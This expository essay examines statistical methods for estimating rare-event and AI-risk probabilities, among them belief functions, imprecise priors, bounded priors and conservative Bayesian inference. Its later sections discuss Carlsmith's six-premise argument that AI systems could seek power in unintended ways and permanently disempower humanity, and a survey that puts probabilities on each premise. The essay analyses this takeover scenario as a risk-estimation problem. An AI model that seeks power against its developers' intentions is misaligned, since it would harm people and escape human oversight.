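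The result depends much more on how the analyst interprets the 85% and 80% that experts A and B did not assign to catastrophe. With no discount, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 32% if those remainders represent ignorance. If they instead represent belief that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's own figure. Lohn therefore warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability.

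Both rules also assume that the experts supply independent evidence. Suppose ten experts have all read the same articles and each has A's triplet. Dempster's rule cuts the ignorance from 70% to about 4%, although nobody has learned anything new. For experts who interpret the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's numbers to a power that serves as the expert's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With equal weights, pooling ten identical triplets gives the same triplet, and pooling A and B gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Logarithmic pooling seems the safer default in debates about AI catastrophe, where experts mostly discuss the same few arguments.

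### Zadeh's example

Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when experts strongly disagree. In a 1984 example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, retold by Sentz and Ferson, one doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives concussion 99% and a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

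Yager's rule avoids this result by giving the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and counting the other 99.99% as ignorance. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a statistics package, instead takes up Haenni's 2005 argument that the inputs were wrong. Each doctor gave zero probability to a disease that the other thought almost certain, which suggests that they were choosing from different lists of diseases. If the analyst assumes only that at least one of them is right, the Belief in "meningitis or concussion" is 98% and the Plausibility of a tumour is about 2%.

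The defence is persuasive because ordinary probability has the same weakness. Multiplying the two doctors' distributions and rescaling them, as Bayes' rule does with a prior and a likelihood, also makes the tumour certain. The zeros in the distributions cause this result, and discounting removes them. If the analyst considers each doctor 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a Belief of 47% each and the tumour 1%. The remaining 5% represents ignorance. But the analyst then has to justify the 90% reliability figure.

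### Sets of priors

Another way to avoid a single prior is to use many at once and report the range of results. In 1996, the statistician Peter Walley proposed such a method, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

For a filter that either fails or works, the method needs only Beta priors. Each has a mean, t, and a weight in extra trials, s, which are 1/2 and 2 for the uniform prior. Walley's model fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. After a failures in n trials, a prior with mean t gives an estimate of (a + st)/(n + s), so the estimates range

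from a/(n + s) to (a + s)/(n + s)

Before any trials, the range is 0 to 1, which expresses complete ignorance about the next result. If the filter then has no failures in 100 trials and s is 2, the range is 0 to 2/102, or about 2%. The uniform prior's estimate of 1/102 is the midpoint. For the filter with 100 failures in 200 trials, the range is 49.5% to 50.5%, so the width of the range now shows the difference between knowing nothing and knowing a lot.

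The 2% is the highest estimate in the set, but the true failure rate could be higher. The prior behind it gives a Beta(2,100) posterior, under which there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 4.6%.

Walley's model also deals with the problem of how to define the outcomes. In one of his examples, somebody has drawn blue, green, blue, blue, green and red marbles from a bag of marbles of unknown colours. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next marble is red is 25% if the possible outcomes are "red" and "not red", but 12.5% if they are ten colours. Walley's range with s = 2 is 12.5% to 37.5% however one divides up the colours.

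The analyst still has to choose the weight s. With s = 1, the upper end of the range for the filter without failures falls from 2% to 1%. Bernard describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the width of the range. If s is close to zero, a single observation gives near certainty, and if s is extremely large, in his words, "You never learn anything!" He lists 1 and 2 as suggested values.

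One argument for setting s to at least 1 comes from Bernard's test of whether the true success rate is at most 50%, given eight successes in ten trials. Depending on the convention or prior, standard methods give values from 1.1% to 5.5%, a range that includes the usual 5% threshold. The set of priors with s = 1 gives exactly this range. That is a good reason not to set s below 1, but it does not show whether 1 or 2 is better.

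### From a range to a decision

A company or government must eventually act, and a range doesn't determine what it should do. Suppose that criminals make 200 attempts a year, an attempt succeeds only if the filter fails, and each success causes $2 million of harm. With no failures in 100 trials and s = 2, the expected harm is between zero and $7.8 million a year. Another safeguard would prevent all this harm for $5 million. A company that acts on the top of the range buys the safeguard, while a company that uses a uniform prior expects $3.9 million of harm and doesn't buy it. With s = 1, the top of the range falls to just under $4 million, so neither company buys the safeguard.

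Supporters can reply that the decision already depended on the prior and that the range only makes this visible. Bernard interprets the ends of the range as betting rates, and a gambler offered odds between them can refuse to bet either way. But a regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system's release cannot abstain in the same way, because delaying also has consequences. A rule such as "act on the highest value" can settle the decision, but it has to be chosen on grounds other than the evidence. SaferAI decided not to use these methods in its risk models.

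Some defenders of probability see no need for a new method. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes every stated probability that AI will destroy humanity as a degree of belief, which reflects a person's state of knowledge rather than a frequency in the world. On this view, someone who knows very little can still give a number. A distribution can also show how much evidence supports that number. Beta(1,3) and Beta(100,300) both have a mean of 25%, but ten trials without the event lower the first mean to 7% and the second only to 24%. Lohn agrees that distributions are better than single numbers, but objects that they impose a structure, such as a uniform or normal shape, that the modeller can rarely justify.

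Wide ranges may also be uninformative. For an event without any trials, Walley's range stays at 0 to 1, and Lohn's triplet with 99.6% ignorance allows almost any conclusion. Lohn suggests that very high Plausibility could motivate more aggressive policy, but that seems a weak basis for action because any danger that nobody has studied would also have a high Plausibility. A wide range is more useful for showing where evidence is missing. An evaluator can narrow the range for a filter by running more trials, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, this is possible only for individual steps leading to it.

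Lohn calls it "an important shortcoming" of his proposal that different combination rules can produce strange and varied results, and he accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool. He would still ask experts for probabilities alongside the separate judgments of the evidence for and against. Those judgments would still be guesses about things nobody knows. They could be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating, or more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claims. Lohn hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to compare the accuracy of the two methods.

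## What a bound does when the true value lies near or beyond it

A bound hardly affects an estimate when the data indicate a value well inside it. If a filter fails in 200 of 1,000 trials, a uniform prior on failure rates from 0 to 50% gives an estimate of 20.1%, the same as a uniform prior from 0 to 100%. The bound starts to matter when the true value is close to it, as is normal for rare events. It matters most when the bound is an assumption and the true value lies outside it.

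### Estimates near a natural bound

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many attacks in a year used AI. The records show only the total, so the analyst subtracts the number of attacks expected without AI. The total varies by chance, so this difference can be negative, which is impossible for the true number of attacks that used AI.

Let θ be the true number and y the measured difference, both expressed in standard errors (the typical size of the chance error), and suppose the error is normal. The analyst uses a flat prior on all values of θ from 0 upwards, which is strictly the limit of uniform priors with ever higher upper ends. The posterior is then a normal curve centred on y, without the part below 0 and rescaled to make up for the loss. Its mean is

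y + φ(y)/Φ(y)

where φ(y) is the height of the standard normal curve at y, and Φ(y) is the area under that curve to the left of y.

A measurement of 3 gives an estimate of 3.004, so the bound makes no practical difference. A measurement of 0 gives 0.80, and a measurement of −1 gives 0.53. If no attacks used AI, every possible measurement gives an estimate above the truth, by 0.90 standard errors on average. Better records reduce the standard error, and the bias shrinks in proportion, so it is still 0.90 standard errors.

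In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about 6% of participants succeeded at the core tasks, and the standard error of the difference between the two groups was about 3.8 percentage points. Suppose the language models had made no difference, and an analyst had used a flat prior that allowed only positive uplift. Over many such trials, the estimated uplift would have averaged about 3.4 percentage points, more than half the success rate. This calculation treats the error as normal, which is a rough approximation with only nine successes. Ruling out negative uplift would also have been an assumption, because a language model can mislead a novice.

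A bound on one quantity can also shift the estimates of others. In that trial, the group with language models did slightly worse than the internet group. If an analyst models the language-model group's success rate as a baseline plus an uplift that can't be negative, the best fit has an uplift of zero and a baseline of 9/153, or 5.9%, instead of the internet group's 6.6%. Lee, Bhattacharya and Subba Rao (2026) derive the general pattern in *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters*. In some samples the estimate of the bounded quantity lands exactly on the bound, and in the rest it follows a skewed distribution that ends there. Estimates of the unbounded quantities change with it, so an analyst can't simply apply the usual error formulas to them.

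### Intervals near a natural bound

A 95% credible interval can have zero coverage when the true value lies on the bound. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, examines statements of the form "θ is at least L", where L is the value with 95% of the posterior probability above it. If θ cannot be below 0 and its true value is 0, such a statement is never correct. Whatever the measurement, L is above 0, because 5% of the posterior probability must lie below L and none of it lies below 0. The statement is still never correct if the stated probability is raised to 99.9%.

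The interval may miss the true value by only a small amount. After a measurement of 0, L is 0.06 standard errors. Coverage also recovers quickly as the true value moves away from the bound. For a 90% interval, Fraser's formula gives a coverage of 33% if the true value is 0.1 standard errors above the bound, 84% at 0.5 and 89% at 1. The failure matters most to an analyst who asks whether there is any effect, since this method excludes zero before anyone has collected data. The flat prior is a poor choice for that question, and someone who thinks AI may have played no part in the attacks should give the value 0 a positive probability of its own.

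Risk analysts more often need an upper limit. An interval from 0 up to such a limit always contains a true value of 0, so its coverage there is 100%, and the error is on the cautious side. The opposite happens when the true value is at an upper bound. If an AI system succeeds at a task every time, a posterior upper limit on its success rate is always below 100%, so the interval never contains the true rate.

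Fraser prefers confidence intervals, which have a chosen coverage whatever the true value is. A common shortcut is to calculate the interval as if there were no bound and then delete the impossible part. This keeps the coverage correct but sometimes deletes the whole interval. For example, a measurement of −1 gives a 68% interval from −1.99 to −0.01, which contains no possible value.

In *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters*, Reiersrud, Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues (2026) build the bound into the calculation. They keep the estimate at or above 0 and work out how the test statistic behaves at each distance from the bound. For the measurement of −1, the 68% interval is then 0 to 0.27. In their particle physics example, which has the same structure as the count of attacks, the expected background is about 30 events but the detector records only 20. The shortcut gives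 a 95% interval of 0 to 0.26 events for the additional signal, while the corrected method gives 0 to 3.77. The shortcut's interval is narrow because the count was unusually low, not because the signal is known precisely.

In simulations with normal errors, both methods achieved the intended coverage. The corrected method's intervals were slightly wider than the other method's when the true value was 0 or 0.25 standard errors, narrower when it was between 0.5 and 2, and equally wide when it was 5. The corrected method's estimates are always possible values, but keeping them so introduces some bias.

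Posteriors become narrow for the same reason. With the flat prior, a measurement of 0 leaves a posterior standard deviation of 0.60, and one of −2.5 leaves only 0.30. The analyst therefore appears more certain the more strongly a measurement conflicts with the bound. *Inadequacies of the Fisher Information Matrix in gravitational-wave parameter estimation* (Rodriguez, Farr and colleagues, 2013) compared posteriors for merging black holes and neutron stars with a standard formula for the achievable precision. Some posteriors were several orders of magnitude narrower than the formula gives. Several of these had much of their probability near a bound of the prior, though Rodriguez and colleagues did not find a fully convincing explanation for the whole discrepancy.

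### No failures in 100 trials

An evaluator who tests a good filter 100 times may well see no failures. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior on the failure rate | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 100% | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Uniform, 0 to 1% | 0.42% | 0.92% |

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Then 99% of evaluators would see no failures in 100 trials, and their estimates would be 98, 50 or 42 times too high, depending on the prior. All three intervals contain the true rate, so checking coverage would not reveal the overestimate. With a uniform prior, an evaluator needs 9,998 trials without a failure to lower the mean to 1 in 10,000, and about 30,000 to lower the upper limit to the same value.

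The same record can also make a filter look better than it is. If the true failure rate is 2.5%, there is an 8% chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials. An evaluator who saw none would get an estimate 2.5 to 6 times too low. The Jeffreys upper limit of 1.9% would fall below the true rate, and the prior with a bound at 1% excludes that rate regardless of the data.

The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work here. The standard error is calculated from the observed rate, so after no failures it is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. If an AI system solves all 100 tasks of a benchmark, the interval likewise has zero width, at 100%. If it solves 98, the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible rates above 100%.

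### Why more data do not remove the prior

In the earlier example, two quite different priors gave almost the same estimate after 1,000 trials with 200 failures. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes this convergence. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal curve around the true value, with a width proportional to 1/√n for n trials, and the prior ceases to matter. The theorem assumes that the true value lies inside the allowed range, not on its edge. *The Bernstein-von Mises Theorem and Nonregular Models* (Bochkina and Green, 2014) proves how the posterior behaves when the true value is on the edge.

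When the true value is inside the range, the likelihood peaks near it. The slope is zero at the peak, so the curvature there determines the shape of the posterior, which is a bell curve. As the curve narrows, the prior becomes nearly constant across it.

If the filter never fails, the likelihood after n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This curve is highest at the bound, p = 0, but it slopes downward there instead of being flat. Its width is proportional to 1/n, much less than the usual 1/√n. The posterior therefore narrows around the true value faster than it usually would, but it doesn't become normal.

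The prior doesn't flatten out either. Near zero, many common priors are proportional to pᵅ⁻¹, where α is 1 for the uniform prior and 0.5 for the Jeffreys prior. A curve of this kind keeps its shape under magnification, so it looks the same between 0 and 0.01% as between 0 and 1%. Multiplying it by e⁻ⁿᵖ gives a Gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on positive values, whose shape depends on α however large n is. The resulting 95% upper limits are:

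| α | 95% upper limit | After 100 trials | After 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 3.00/n | 3.0% | 0.030% |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 1.92/n | 1.9% | 0.019% |
| 0.05 | 0.27/n | 0.27% | 0.0027% |

All three limits fall as the trials continue, but the uniform prior's limit stays 11 times as high as the steepest prior's. Bochkina and Green point out that a statistician can make the interval as short as desired, even after a single observation, by choosing α close enough to zero. If the filter never fails, the short interval is correct. If it fails 1% of the time, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials and reporting an upper limit of 0.27%.

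Few real failure rates are exactly zero, but the result still applies to a filter that fails once in 10,000 uses, as long as the evaluator has run far fewer than 10,000 trials and seen no failures. After 100,000 trials, with about ten failures, the likelihood peaks at a rate above zero, and the choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors makes little difference. So when failures are rare, the number observed is a better guide than the number of trials to whether the data have outweighed the prior.

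A true value on a bound does not always lead to a Gamma distribution. In the normal measurement example, when the true value is 0, the slope of the likelihood at 0 is zero on average. Bochkina and Green show that the posterior then resembles a normal curve cut off at the bound, with a width again proportional to 1/√n. In that case, the influence of a prior that is finite and positive at the bound fades as data accumulate, but the estimate is still biased.

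### The worst prior compatible with the evidence

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, have long had to draw conclusions from tests without failures. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that uniform and Jeffreys priors can introduce a "dangerously optimistic bias" in this situation. For a filter that fails once in 10,000 uses, however, the same priors were too pessimistic, giving estimates that were far too high.

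A uniform prior on a filter's failure rate can lead to overconfidence, even though it gives only a 1% probability to rates below 1%. It spreads the other 99% evenly over rates from 1% to 100%, and 100 successful trials rule out most of that range. The posterior probability that the rate is below 1% then rises to 64%. If the prior had instead put that 99% just above a rate of 1%, 100 successes would have been almost as likely on either side of 1%, and the probability would have stayed at about 1%. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the uniform prior's assumption that a filter with a failure rate above 1% probably fails much more often than that.

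Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this assumption. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst result that any prior compatible with them could give. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues that such a statement is easier to justify than a full distribution, and that with little or no failure data, any particular family of distributions is questionable. Walley's method also uses a set of priors but reports the whole range of results, whereas conservative Bayesian inference checks only whether the worst result is acceptable.

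*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the problem for the probability that software handles a given number of future uses without failing. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a filter's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and has no other beliefs about the rate. The filter passes 100 trials, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it passes another 100. The prior that makes this chance lowest puts 90% of its probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the highest that the stated belief allows, and the other 10% on a rate of 8.2 in 1,000.

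The failure rate of 0.82% is low because a worse filter would probably have failed already. A prior that put the 10% on a failure rate of 100% would do no harm, since the first successful trial would rule that rate out. A filter with a failure rate of 0.82% has a 44% chance of passing the first 100 trials and a substantial chance of failing in the next 100. Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a worst-case chance of 88% that the filter passes the next 100.

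The uniform prior gives only 50%. This can be lower than the worst case because the assessor's stated beliefs rule out the uniform prior, which gives failure rates below 1 in 1,000 a probability of 0.1% rather than 90%. Whether the conservative method is more cautious than a uniform prior therefore depends on those beliefs. In this example, the result depends mostly on the assessor's 90% belief. Even 1,000 successful trials would raise the worst case only to 90%, because the worst prior leaves most of its probability at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and a filter with that rate passes 100 trials only 90.5% of the time.

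Salako and Muhammad stress that this kind of conservatism is "relative, not absolute". The worst prior for predicting the next 100 trials differs from the worst prior for the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, so an assessor who uses one pessimistic prior for every question will not always be cautious. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may not be, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. Trials in AI evaluations can easily be dependent. If 100 trials consist of ten prompts in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a prompt succeed or fail together, the evaluator effectively has ten trials. If none fail, the mean failure rate under a uniform prior is then 8.3%, not the 0.98% that 100 independent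 trials would give.

Testing alone is seldom enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that some systems would have to operate without failure for an infeasibly long time, and finds that prior knowledge helps substantially when an autonomous vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road tests. This knowledge is probably harder to obtain for a language model. Salako and Muhammad's examples of evidence include code that engineers have analysed in detail for correctness, and nobody can check a language model's behaviour that way. If the 90% is only an expert's impression, the method shows what that impression implies in the worst case but provides no evidence for it.

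### A true value above an assumed bound

The errors described so far can occur even when the prior allows the true value. Suppose instead that an expert is sure the filter fails at most 10% of the time, and the modeller enters a uniform prior from 0 to 10%. The filter then fails in 30 of 100 trials.

Without the bound, the posterior mean would be 30.4%, with a 95% credible interval from about 22% to 40%. With the bound, the mean is about 9.6%, and 95% of the probability lies between 8.8% and 10%. A reader who sees only this second result would conclude that the evaluator had measured the failure rate very precisely.

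More data make the problem worse. After 300 failures in 1,000 trials, the posterior mean is 9.96%, and 95% of the probability lies above 9.87%. The likelihood is still rising steeply where the prior cuts it off, so the posterior peaks at the bound and has a width proportional to 1/n, as with the filter that never failed. It narrows faster than a posterior around the correct value would, but it converges on the bound instead of the true value.

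If the failure rate really were 10%, the chance of 30 or more failures in 100 trials would be about one in 40 million. The posterior doesn't show this because it compares the allowed values only with each other, even though all of them fit the data poorly. The pile-up near the bound is a warning sign, but a modeller who passes only the mean to the next stage of a risk model won't see it. With 200 attempts a year and $2 million of harm whenever the filter fails, the model would predict annual harm of $38 million instead of about $120 million.

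A bound that is only slightly too low is harder to notice. Suppose the filter fails in 12 of the 100 trials. The bound then lowers the estimate by a third, from 12.7% to 8.5%. With the bound, 95% of the probability lies above about 6.2%. This posterior looks unremarkable, and 12 failures would not be surprising if the true rate were 10%.

### The value of a correct bound

A correct bound contains information, so leaving out every bound that isn't certain can make estimates less accurate. In the normal measurement example, the flat prior on values from 0 upwards produces biased estimates, but their average squared error is never greater than that of the raw measurement. The two errors are equal if the true value is 0. The bound lowers the average squared error by 41% if the true value is one standard error, and by 29% if it is two.

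Hamura (2021), in *Bayesian Point Estimation and Predictive Density Estimation for the Binomial Distribution*, studies the same question for success and failure counts when the probability is known to lie below some limit. He compares a Beta prior with the same prior cut off at that limit. If the limit is low enough, the cut-off prior has a smaller average error for every permitted true value. He also proves that a correct limit can leave the error no smaller for some permitted values, as happens with a uniform prior, 100 trials and a limit above about 99%. A limit that high excludes almost nothing, so the exception has little practical importance.

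The table compares a uniform prior on the full range with one cut off at 1%. Errors are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, which measure the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| True failure rate | Trials | Error without the bound | Error with a bound at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 100 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.9% | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 3% | 100 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 3% | 1,000 | 0.55 | 2.0 |

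A correct bound helps most when data are scarce. With 100 trials, it removes almost three-quarters of the error, and even the wrong bound does only slightly worse than no bound. With 1,000 trials, the correct bound helps little, while the wrong one nearly quadruples the error. This favours using bounds in fields with as little data as AI risk, but average error counts overestimates and underestimates equally. The wrong bound always makes the estimate too low, whereas without it the estimate in these cases is on average slightly too high. For a safety decision, an estimate that is too low is usually worse.

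A modeller with some data can keep most of a bound's benefit, with less of the risk, by giving a small probability to values beyond it. Suppose the prior for the filter's failure rate spreads 95% of its probability evenly from 0 to 10%, and the other 5% evenly from 10% to 100%. After no failures in 100 trials, the result is practically the same as with a strict bound at 10%. If there are 30 failures instead, nearly all the posterior probability is above 10%, and the mean is 30.4%.

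In a simulation without data, placing 5% of the probability above the old 10% bound raises the mean failure rate from 5% to 7.5% and the expected harm by half, and nothing corrects these increases. The modeller then has to defend the 5% and the shape of the distribution above the bound, which are two more judgments like the one the expert had to make about the 10%.

Moving a strict bound further out can also affect the estimate. *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with the Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but can have heavier tails. A number called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy the tails are, and above about 30 the distribution is hard to tell from a normal one. A uniform prior on this number from 2 to 100 gives a 71% chance to values above 30. If a cautious modeller raises the upper bound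 to 1,000, that chance becomes 97%, and the prior nearly excludes the heavy tails that make extreme losses more likely.

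## What happens when many uncertain factors are multiplied

Suppose an attack works only if six separate steps all succeed. A modeller who knows nothing about the steps gives each step's success probability a uniform prior from 0 to 100%. None of these priors favours any value, but together they imply that the attack will almost certainly fail.

### Six uniform priors

If the six probabilities are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. Each has a mean of 1/2, so the mean probability that the whole attack succeeds is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6%.

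The median of the product is lower still, at 0.34%. The negative logarithm of the product is the sum of the negative logarithms of the six probabilities. If each probability is uniform between 0 and 1, its negative logarithm has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The sum of six independent variables of this kind has a Gamma distribution with a median of 5.67, so the median of the product is exp(−5.67).

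| Number of steps | Mean of the product | Median | Chance that the product exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.9% | 40% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.34% | 3% |

When probabilities are multiplied, low values affect the product most because high values can't make up for them. Six steps at 60% each give a total of 4.7%. If one step falls to 10%, the total drops to 0.8%, and raising another to 100%, the maximum, only brings the total back to 1.3%.

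The number of steps is partly the modeller's choice. If a modeller splits "get into the network" into "steal a password" and "get past the second login check", with a uniform prior on each, the mean overall probability halves even though the modeller has learned nothing about the attack. For six equally likely steps to give a mean overall probability of 50%, each would need a mean of 89%.

Assumed bounds also compound. An expert might cautiously cap the probability of each step at 90%, since few plans are certain to work. With six steps, the total probability then cannot exceed about 53%.

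All this changes if the steps depend on a common factor. Suppose the attacker's skill determines the outcome of every step, so that all six have the same unknown probability p, with a uniform prior. The total is then p⁶, which has a mean of 1/7, or 14%, nine times as high as before. The median is 1.6%, and the chance of a total above 10% rises from 3% to 32%. For two factors, the general rule is

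mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive when x and y tend to be high together. Suppose both are probabilities distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of their product is 1/4. If they are always equal, the covariance is 1/12 and the mean is 1/3.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In AI risk, much of the debate about such products concerns one chain of premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that an existential catastrophe would follow if all of these came true by 2070:

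1. Developers can build, at an acceptable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
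4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them is correct even though the events are connected. This does not justify drawing the six probabilities independently in a simulation, because someone who learns that AI systems are easier to control than expected should probably lower the third, fourth and fifth together.

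Carlsmith arrived at about 5%, an estimate he called "highly-unstable" and raised to more than 10% in May 2022. In an online discussion, he gave his range as 0.1% to 40%.

One objection in that discussion was that a long chain tends to produce estimates that are too low. People may not raise the later probabilities enough when they assume that the earlier premises are true, and a catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought that such scenarios might add a percentage point or two, and he included an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. He also replied that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. A forecaster agreed, based on experience with geopolitical questions, where people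 tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and dividing the question usually lowers their estimates.

### A survey instead of single numbers

In 2022 a health economist writing under the pseudonym Froolow replaced the single numbers in this chain with a range of opinions. He entered his essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented. To match the contest question, Froolow assumed that AGI would be invented and dropped the 2070 deadline. He also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI.

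He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. In the table, an "aligned" system is one that pursues the goals its developers intended.

| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
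| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI encounters situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Direct estimate of the total** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

These averages are geometric means of odds. To calculate one, Froolow converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), took their geometric mean and converted the result back to a probability. For 1% and 50%, this gives 9.1%, whereas the arithmetic mean is 25.5%. The method doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so he changed them to 1% and 99%.

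He then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the question of why humans have found no alien civilisations. For each step, a program picked one respondent's answer at random, so a single run could combine answers from six different people. The program then multiplied the six answers. It repeated the whole process 5,000 times.

About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%, which Froolow presented as his best estimate of the risk. But he put more weight on the shape of the distribution and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

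With the experts' answers alone, between 35% and 40% of the products were below 3%. An adjusted version of the estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers gave a similar result. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The 1.6% figure therefore depends heavily on a few very low answers, which could have come from people who had not thought much about the question.

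### Mean or median

Uncertainty alone does not change the mean of a product of independent factors, even though the contrast between 18.7% and 1.6% suggests that accounting for it cuts the risk by more than nine-tenths. Froolow's data confirm this. When he multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions, he got 9.7%, and the arithmetic mean of his 5,000 simulated products was also about 9.7%.

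The fall to 1.6% therefore comes from changing the type of average. Using the arithmetic mean for each step instead of the geometric mean of odds lowers the product from 18.7% to 9.7%. Summarising the simulated products by the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean then lowers the result by a factor of six.

Critics argued that decisions should depend on the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. One of them imagined a bet that pays only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. The probability of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet gains $5 on average, but somebody who used the 9% would expect to lose $11 and would turn it down.

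The same method worked for alien civilisations because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know the chance that there are no others, which depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the galaxy would contain 10 billion civilisations or only ours. The average number of others would be 5 billion, but there would be a 50% chance that there were none. With AI risk, the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, so the chance of catastrophe is the mean of the distribution. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%.

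The MTAIR (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) project, which models arguments about AI risk, made this distinction when it published an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain. Users can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of his reviewers, whose median estimate of the total was about 9%. They can also replace each number with a distribution and widen it. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, the median of the total falls to about 0.75% as the distributions widen, while the mean hardly moves. The team concluded that the fall in risk is an illusion for anyone who bases decisions on expected outcomes.

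The mean did fall slightly in that model because the team kept the median of each step fixed while widening its distribution. The same choice can lower the mean much more. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of 90%, which gives a total of 53%. A modeller then gives each step a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, with the median still at 90% and a standard deviation of 2. The mean of each step falls to about 80% because there is more room below 90% than above it, and the mean of the total falls to 26%. If the modeller had kept the means at 90%, the mean of the total would have stayed at 53%. A modeller who replaces point estimates with distributions therefore has to decide whether each estimate was a mean or a median, and experts often don't specify which when they give a best guess.

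Froolow answered that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and that any single number obscures the more important question of whether the risk is high or low. He compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where the average risk of an electrical fire is 10% a year. If one bad electrician wired some of the houses, the true risk is 50% in those and 1% in the others. An owner should first find out who did the wiring, because only a dangerous house needs new wiring. For the same reason, he wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

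That is a good argument for looking at distributions, but it assumes that the spread of survey answers corresponds to different states of the world. One critic imagined two people who would both answer 50% when asked for the chance of survival. The first believes the difficulty of controlling AI is known and leaves a 50% chance. The second believes the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance. Only the second has a reason to investigate similar to the house owner's. Froolow did not ask his respondents for distributions, so his results mostly describe how much they disagree with each other.

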